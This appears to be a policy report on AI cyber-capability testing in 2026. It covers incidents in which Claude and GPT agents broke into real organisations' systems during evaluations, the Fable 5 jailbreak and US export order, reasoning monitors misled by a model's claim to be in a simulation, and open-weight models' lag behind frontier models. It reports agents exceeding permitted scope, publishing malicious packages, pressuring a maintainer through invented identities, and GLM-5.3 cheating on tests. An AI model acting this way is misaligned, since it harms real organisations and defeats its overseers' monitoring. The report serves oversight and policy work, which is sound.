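OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own hacking-test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic and Irregular, which built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The models read in their prompts that they had none, but the machines were online. Claude mostly treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

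Intrusions occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a government team doing 500 runs would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one. But the rate depends heavily on the exercise. Four of the six runs used the same exercise, in which the invented target shared its name with a real company. Testers would probably learn more by recreating such conditions than by doing more runs of an ordinary exercise.

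The search also missed a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody noticed it for about seven months, until Anthropic found more records from machines with internet access in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, meaning that the main fault lay in how people had set up the tests rather than in how the models behaved. By September it had changed its mind, mostly because of Claude Mythos 5, which had published a booby-trapped software package in a public repository. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation.

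Anthropic's researchers tested that explanation by changing the evidence and restarting the model at various points in the record. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

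Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. It normally runs Irregular's exercises before release, so it had probably released Mythos 5 without knowing what the model had done. A government test of hacking ability might not have helped, because a high score shows that a model can break into a network but not whether it will stay inside the one it has permission to attack.

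On 9 October Anthropic disclosed some milder cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and accessing data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to a police department about a homicide and offered what looked like a witness's recollection, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

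Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That should prevent similar cases in tests, but some of the cases came from Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, which often needs the web.

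### When a government's own test went wrong

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, a security alarm went off at Britain's AISI. One of its test systems was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI was using the system for its 122 runs on two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs.

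Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse. Later agents found them, so the runs were not independent, and 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this on its own.

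AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks that belonged to the exercise. But AISI had not told the agents to stay off the rest of the internet or to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible by permitted means. Agents misbehaved in some correctly prepared runs too, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

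AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alarm, but the misbehaviour had started three days earlier and nobody had been monitoring the runs in real time. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on someone being alert.

AISI is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This will make some tests less realistic, because an agent in a sealed network has only the tools the testers thought to provide and can't download others as a criminal could. The loss seems acceptable, since testers can copy common hacking tools into the network beforehand and allow access to a list of approved sites.

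The incidents could also affect what developers are willing to share. Anthropic now sets requirements for outside partners before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A government that wants versions with reduced safeguards should expect questions about its own containment, which would seem reasonable after the July incidents.

### Cryptographic weaknesses found inside the labs

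A model can create a danger without breaking into anything. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found it in 60 hours for about $100,000.

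The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Strength is measured by the exponent, so a key that would have taken 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the attack without putting users at risk.

By December Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses that they reported to the US government. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but the companies did not announce a pause in the statement.

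The companies may well be right about the threat, but outsiders can't check while the details stay secret. A test just before release would come too late to prevent this kind of harm, because the danger comes from a written result that a thief could copy and use without the model. Repairs are also slower than for ordinary software flaws, since replacing a widely used form of encryption typically takes years.

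### Three days of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented problem after a release involves Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two Anthropic models that came out on 9 June 2026 and share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used, and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. A way around Fable 5's filters could therefore be serious, because it would give users access to a model that was very good at hacking.

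Researchers at Amazon soon wrote prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

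Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut both models down for everyone. It complied but objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

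The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When the company later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

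Anthropic's evidence is more specific than anything the government has published, and the bypass looks minor based on what is public. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat the comparison.

Bad relations probably made the dispute worse. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after it learned that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic said the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing a threat.

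### How bad is a bypass?

Nobody had an agreed way to settle the argument. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four questions about any jailbreak:

| Question | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|
| How much does it add to what existing tools can do? | Little, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
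| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | Apparently few |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | The prompting looks easy, but the step to a real attack is unclear |
| How easily can someone discover it? | Probably quite easily, since it resembles an ordinary request to fix code |

(The answers in the second column are a rough reading of the public evidence. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a score.)

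The table helps explain how sensible people could have disagreed. An official who thought mostly about how easy the bypass was would have been alarmed, while an engineer who asked what it added would not. A shared scale would at least show whether they were arguing about how easy the bypass was or about what it added. The scores would be more convincing if someone other than the developer assigned them.

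### Had government testers seen Fable 5 first?

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own teams to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before launch. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Neither government appears to have confirmed this publicly. Anthropic's statement also leaves out which American agency took part, how many of the hours were the government's, and which version of the safeguards the agency attacked. It mentions tests of safeguards but not of hacking ability. So government testers had probably seen Fable 5 in some form before 9 June, but it is unknown whether they had enough time with the final version. CAISI has since tested both the original safeguards and their replacement, but its test of the originals may have come after the order.

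Even a good safeguards test can't match the public's attempts to get past them. Suppose 100 million people use a model and one in 10,000 spends an hour trying to get past its filters. That is 10,000 hours of attempts, probably more than all the testers managed in weeks. Most of those people will be much less skilled than a professional tester, but a few won't be, and one success can spread online. A finding about safeguards can therefore go out of date within days of release, as this one did. A finding about the underlying model's hacking ability usually lasts longer, because a jailbreak mostly makes existing ability available, though new tools or further training may increase it.

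### Can using a model be an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad.

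Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

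The main legal question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The weights never leave Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

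The government also has a reasonable argument that an answer helping a foreigner build a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which can include software for cyberattacks. But this argument applies much better to dangerous answers than to the whole model, which mostly helps people with ordinary work. The rule on military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas the order applied to every foreign national.

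The government could more easily defend a control on the model weights themselves, but this would not restrict ordinary users, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could also deny access to some of the foreign researchers at Anthropic who were best placed to fix the problem.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, so a court may never rule on that argument, and another developer could receive a similar letter without knowing whether it is lawful.

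### How the models came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned while Fable 5 stayed offline. This order makes sense because the users of Mythos 5 were a short list of vetted organisations. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks, according to Fortune (2026).

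The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, such a drastic order is hard to justify.

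The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop expects it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work. Attackers and defenders who lose access to Fable 5 may be able to do the same simple task with GPT-5.5, so the fix may have had little effect on security either way.

The order may have a longer-term effect on developers' cooperation with government testing. A legal expert quoted anonymously in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why a developer would volunteer for testing if it thought the results were inaccurate and could lead to such aggressive action. Anthropic instead promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, computing power, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. But the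 company had just lost its two best models for more than two weeks, so its offer may be weak evidence of what other developers would do voluntarily.

### Earlier notice, monitoring and retesting

A developer could tell the government about a powerful model when it starts using the model internally, well before the model has a release date. For OpenAI's research model, that might have meant giving notice in May instead of July. Notice alone would have achieved little, since OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs in May and the people running the July response didn't understand them. It would be more useful if developers also had to report strange behaviour, such as agents passing messages they shouldn't, to someone outside the testing team. Anthropic's promise of earlier access covers the period before a broad release, so it may not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

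OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their controls. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that they paused some training and slowed some releases after the incidents, though neither stopped altogether. OpenAI now monitors written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is given tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment before they run, then ends the task and alerts a person.

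Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning have a serious weakness, because that reasoning can mislead them. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on earlier incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor too. AISI's alarm responded to unusual network traffic, which the agent could not have hidden by rationalising its actions. Testers should probably use both kinds of monitoring and stop a test if there is any unexpected connection to the outside world.

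After release, a developer can look for misuse in its customers' requests. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which it admits has hurt it with customers. It has also started a programme for security researchers to report new bypasses. Government testers learn of these findings only if the developer shares them. A shared record of serious bypasses would let them check whether a method that works on one company's model also works on another's.

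Because governments can't repeat a 30-day test every time a developer adjusts a filter, they could keep a collection of known jailbreaks and hacking tasks and rerun it automatically after each significant change, at little cost. Experts would test the model again when there is a new checkpoint, a much better attack harness or a credible report like Amazon's. CAISI's work on Fable 5 suggests that a focused retest can take days or weeks rather than months. Each retest should also count how many legitimate security requests the model refuses, because a developer under pressure can pass a safeguards test by blocking more of them.

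## Which models does the review not reach?

The American review covers a closed model if its developer takes part and the model's hacking ability exceeds a secret threshold. Open-weight models are exempt, according to the leaks. Foreign developers have little reason to volunteer. An American developer can also decline, or train a model that falls just below the threshold. Some models fall into more than one of these groups, such as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which is both foreign and open-weight.

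### The exemption for open-weight models

On 4 August 2026 the White House went through its framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Meta and Nvidia also develop open models, which the framework does not cover.

The White House has not published a reason for the exemption. TechCentral.ie infers that it is meant to keep the United States competitive with China. A week earlier, Trump said he didn't want restrictions under which "all of a sudden we come in second to China". He was talking about AI rules in general, so the remark is only weak evidence of why open models are exempt.

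The competition argument has some merit, because Chinese developers can publish models whenever they like, and some users would switch to them if American open developers had to wait. Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and the developer can't change or withdraw a model the hospital depends on.

That last benefit is also the main reason to object to the exemption. As UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out, a developer can never take a model back once its weights are public. If testers find a problem in a closed model a week after launch, the developer can add a filter that day. With an open-weight model, the last chance to act on a test is before release, and the American framework doesn't require a test then.

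The exemption probably does little harm as long as American open-weight models trail the closed ones, because testing them would mostly reveal abilities that other models already have. It would be a serious mistake if an American open-weight model ever became the best at hacking, and nothing in the leaks suggests an exception for that case.

### Testing foreign models after release

Governments test foreign models anyway, usually once they are public. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, because it could download the weights and run them on its own servers. No company could change the model during testing or read the testers' prompts. American developers grant those conditions only by agreement, if at all. But attackers could download the model on the same day as CAISI.

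The Beijing company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline, but they ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

ExploitBench tests whether models can write exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24% but far below the leading American models. It never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws.

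The testers also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. NIST concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot later released the model's weights, according to TechInformed.

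CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier across hacking, mathematics, science, software engineering and abstract reasoning combined. On the only cyber benchmark, a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag tasks called CTF-Archive-Diamond, V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%, level with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, and far below GPT-5.5's 71%.

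CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, gives separate results for hacking:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months before it. Two newer American models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were clearly better at hacking. Two weeks before CAISI's assessment, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had described GLM-5.2 as a rival to those two models in agentic work, at roughly half the cost. That may be fair for ordinary tasks.

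GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how the user phrased the request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't mention a malicious purpose. CAISI notes that users who run the model themselves can remove its refusals, so these results show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.

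Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights on 25 August, three days earlier than planned, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. CAISI's assessment came on 17 September, more than three weeks after anyone could download the model, and rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

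Anthropic's researchers were the most alarmed by GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare its ability to build exploits with that of Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

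Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had staked a lot on restricting access to Mythos Preview, so it had reasons to stress the danger. Irregular's findings were more moderate. In its tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

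### How to measure the lag

Researchers measure how many months an open model lags behind the leading closed models by finding the first of those models that performed as well, then counting the time between the two releases.

UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 directly with closed models. On 70 tasks that each test a single skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the institute's simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed.

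CAISI uses a statistical method from educational testing, item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

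CAISI converts points into months by comparing the score with the trend of the leading American models. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. If the frontier rose steadily from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, it gained about 58 points a month, so the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score equals roughly two weeks. Statistical noise is therefore a minor problem compared with the choice of benchmarks.

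Other researchers get similar figures. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimates open models trail by about 5.7 months, based on time horizons for 291 tasks. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index.

| Source | Open-weight model | What it measured | Lag in months |
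|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Single-skill hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks, mostly exploit writing | 6–7 |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Hacking time horizons | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models | General ability | 4 |

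### Why the estimates differ

How far GLM-5.2 lags in UK AISI's tests depends heavily on the type of task. It is four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on whole networks. The institute treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few networks, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on them because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

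Results also depend on who picks the benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked about as good as models only two months old. CAISI's eight-month estimate is more believable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some were private, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained on the private ones.

Memory can also inflate a score. Testers at Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had recalled the original code from training, which can reveal what the testers changed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model kept doing this in separate tests that explicitly forbade it. Closed models also recall code, so recall could make the lag look larger or smaller than it is.

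*How far behind are open models?* explains that the first model to pass a given score has often done so partly by luck. If testers run twenty closed models and three open ones, a closed model is more likely to pass early by chance, which makes open models' lag look longer than it is.

The biggest problem with these figures is that they all describe past abilities. In June, GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February, but Mythos Preview had made a big jump in April. Defenders mostly care about how long open models would take to match that jump, and GLM-5.2's score didn't show this.

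The evidence conflicts on how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models. If Anthropic's exploit counts are representative, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview in about four and a half months. By Barry's estimate, GLM-5.3 had reached only the frontier level of January or February, so it still hadn't caught up with Mythos Preview. A more recent case falls in between. In December, AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro, also open-weight, comparable to Claude Mythos 5 from June, a lag of at most six months.

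### What four or seven months would buy

Suppose freely available models trail the best closed ones by *L* months. About *L* months after a closed model appears, anyone can download a similar one and remove its safeguards. Review and restricted access therefore give defenders at most about *L* months.

This example uses the four months that UK AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on short tasks and the seven months at the top of Barry's range. Alder, the invented developer, gives Juniper to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November.

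| | *L* = 4 | *L* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A similar open-weight model appears | 1 February | 1 May |
| Head start for Alder's partners | 4 months | 7 months |
| Head start for defenders who wait for the public release | 3 months | 6 months |
| Updates by a water company that patches once a quarter | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |

Alder can't lengthen this period much by delaying Juniper's public release. If it postponed the release to January, the open-weight model would still arrive in February under the shorter estimate, and the water company would have had Juniper for only one month. However, a later release could also delay the open-weight model if its developer trains it on Juniper's answers, a practice called distillation.

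The first partners for Mythos Preview got access on 7 April, 20 weeks before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. The organisations that Anthropic added in June had about 12 weeks, and CISA had about 11. By 2 November, almost seven months after the first partners got access, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of those reports were recent, but the figure still suggests that even the longer estimate is too short for volunteers working at that pace.

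### What attackers already use

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that many attackers already manage without the newest abilities. This weakens the calculation's assumption that attackers are waiting for them. According to CyberScoop, the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not original, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

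No test of an unreleased model could have stopped those attacks, because they relied on abilities that were already public. The resold access is a separate problem, because it lets a criminal use a leading closed model with no lag, although the safeguards are still on.

Open models make repeated attacks very cheap. UK AISI estimates that a long run on one of its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro is by far the weakest of the three, but an attacker could use it to try 70 poorly defended companies for the price of one attempt with Opus.

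The rise since September followed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two are connected. On 6 October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model after more than a month, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models, as Blanco reports. His observation is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it's weaker evidence that attackers aren't using the model, because someone who runs it on their own machine leaves no records with Z.ai.

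Defenders use open-weight models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face relied partly on such models to fight them off, according to The Decoder.

Because such models are spreading, a column in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing their own systems and those of companies. The NCSC's findings support its advice on security. But even if every ability eventually spreads, a delay of four to seven months has some value to a bank that can patch in two weeks.

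### Developers who decline or fall below the threshold

There is no public list of participants, so outsiders can't tell which American developers have declined. Meta attended the August meeting, for example, but that doesn't show that its closed models go through the tests.

A closed model whose developer declines review can be harder to test than a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI could buy an ordinary account after the launch, but the developer would see the prompts and could ban the testers, and the safeguards would be on. Booz Allen had this last problem when Grok 4.7 refused its attack requests. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, it tested the American ones with their outer safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer couldn't have done.

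Reviewers can reasonably ignore weak models, but some models below the threshold may be more capable than they look. A startup could download GLM-5.3, train it further to break into computer systems and sell the result to security firms. The new model might be better at hacking than some reviewed models, but nobody would notice unless the startup asked for a test or a government tested it on its own initiative. Models that once passed a threshold can also drop out of the review if the threshold rises as frontier models improve.

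### A warning for everyone, at the expense of a few

One can read all this as a reason to keep reviewing the leading closed models. Open models have repeatedly matched their abilities some months later, so testing the best closed model also helps predict what open models will be able to do. In April, AISI's results for Mythos Preview gave companies a rough idea of what criminals might be able to download by autumn. Testing only open-weight models would have given companies the same information months later, when the models were already available to attackers.

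Limiting the review to closed models can also be seen as unfair to the companies that cooperate. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, objected in August that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. According to TechCentral.ie, he said the deeper problem is the lack of a predictable process set out in law.

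The lag gives some idea of how large this burden could be. If the review delays a closed model by 30 days and free alternatives arrive after four months, the developer loses about a quarter of the time it would have had a better model to sell. With a seven-month lag, it loses about a seventh. A developer that schedules the tests before its planned release loses much less, but it still risks an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline. Z.ai took no such risk when it published GLM-5.3, and the American companies that lost customers to it would have been those that let the government test their models.

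## Should the review be compulsory, public and independent?

A law could require every leading American developer to go through the same review, so that no company would gain by staying out. The Trump administration has shown no interest in such a law. Executive Order 14409 bars officials from using its testing section as a basis for licensing, and the White House has since relied on developers' promises. In late September, AI developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House that would in effect have the industry police itself, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

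Trump calls the accord "morally binding". In October he set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which has until mid-February to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and one of those leaders is building a system for labs to report breaches and jailbreaks. But the first official meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Companies therefore don't know what will happen if they report a breach late.

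### The race with China

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued against restrictions in June, after the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. He wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to say that America would win the AI race by being pro-innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (quoted in Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*).

Sacks has a point about time, since a 30-day wait uses up part of an American developer's short lead over free Chinese models. Delay could also make it harder for labs to raise money. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that government control over releases was "hugely bearish" for investors. If he is right, labs would have less to spend on their next models.

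Five Democratic senators drew the opposite conclusion from the same race. In a letter of 3 August (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), they argued that unpredictability drives customers to Chinese models. A hospital chain that saw Claude Fable 5 go offline overnight might decide not to build anything important on an American model. The senators wanted Congress and the administration to write a public framework into law. In the meantime, they asked nine questions, covering the standard for restricting a model, the legal powers behind each restriction, and how a company could present its own evidence or appeal.

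The senators' argument makes sense, but their evidence for it is fairly weak. They noted that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the order against Fable 5, but share prices move for many reasons. They also pointed out that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July breach. That happened because American models refused the work, and no government review was involved. (The senators suggested that fear of the government might make developers' models refuse too much.)

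Sacks and the senators were objecting to sudden restrictions, and a compulsory test with a fixed timetable would not necessarily add to those. A developer that knew in March that the government would need 30 days in September to test its model could plan for them. The race is a much stronger argument against a review that has no deadline or that lets officials hold a model back indefinitely.

### Would existing law be enough?

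The House Oversight Committee heard both sides on 2 December (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, asked Congress to require hacking tests before release, reports of serious incidents, and access for independent evaluators.

Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know first where existing laws fall short. He also asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. That is a good objection to putting particular benchmarks in a statute, because the hardest British hacking range went from unsolved to solved in every run within one generation of models. It is a weaker objection to a law that requires access and lets the testers choose the tests.

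Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, argued that the summer's hacks came from human decisions, because people designed the test environments, issued the logins and started the runs. In his view, the law could require those people to take reasonable care and hold them responsible if they didn't. The record partly supports him. Anthropic's incidents, for example, arose from a misunderstanding about internet access, though the company later put more of the blame on its models' recklessness.

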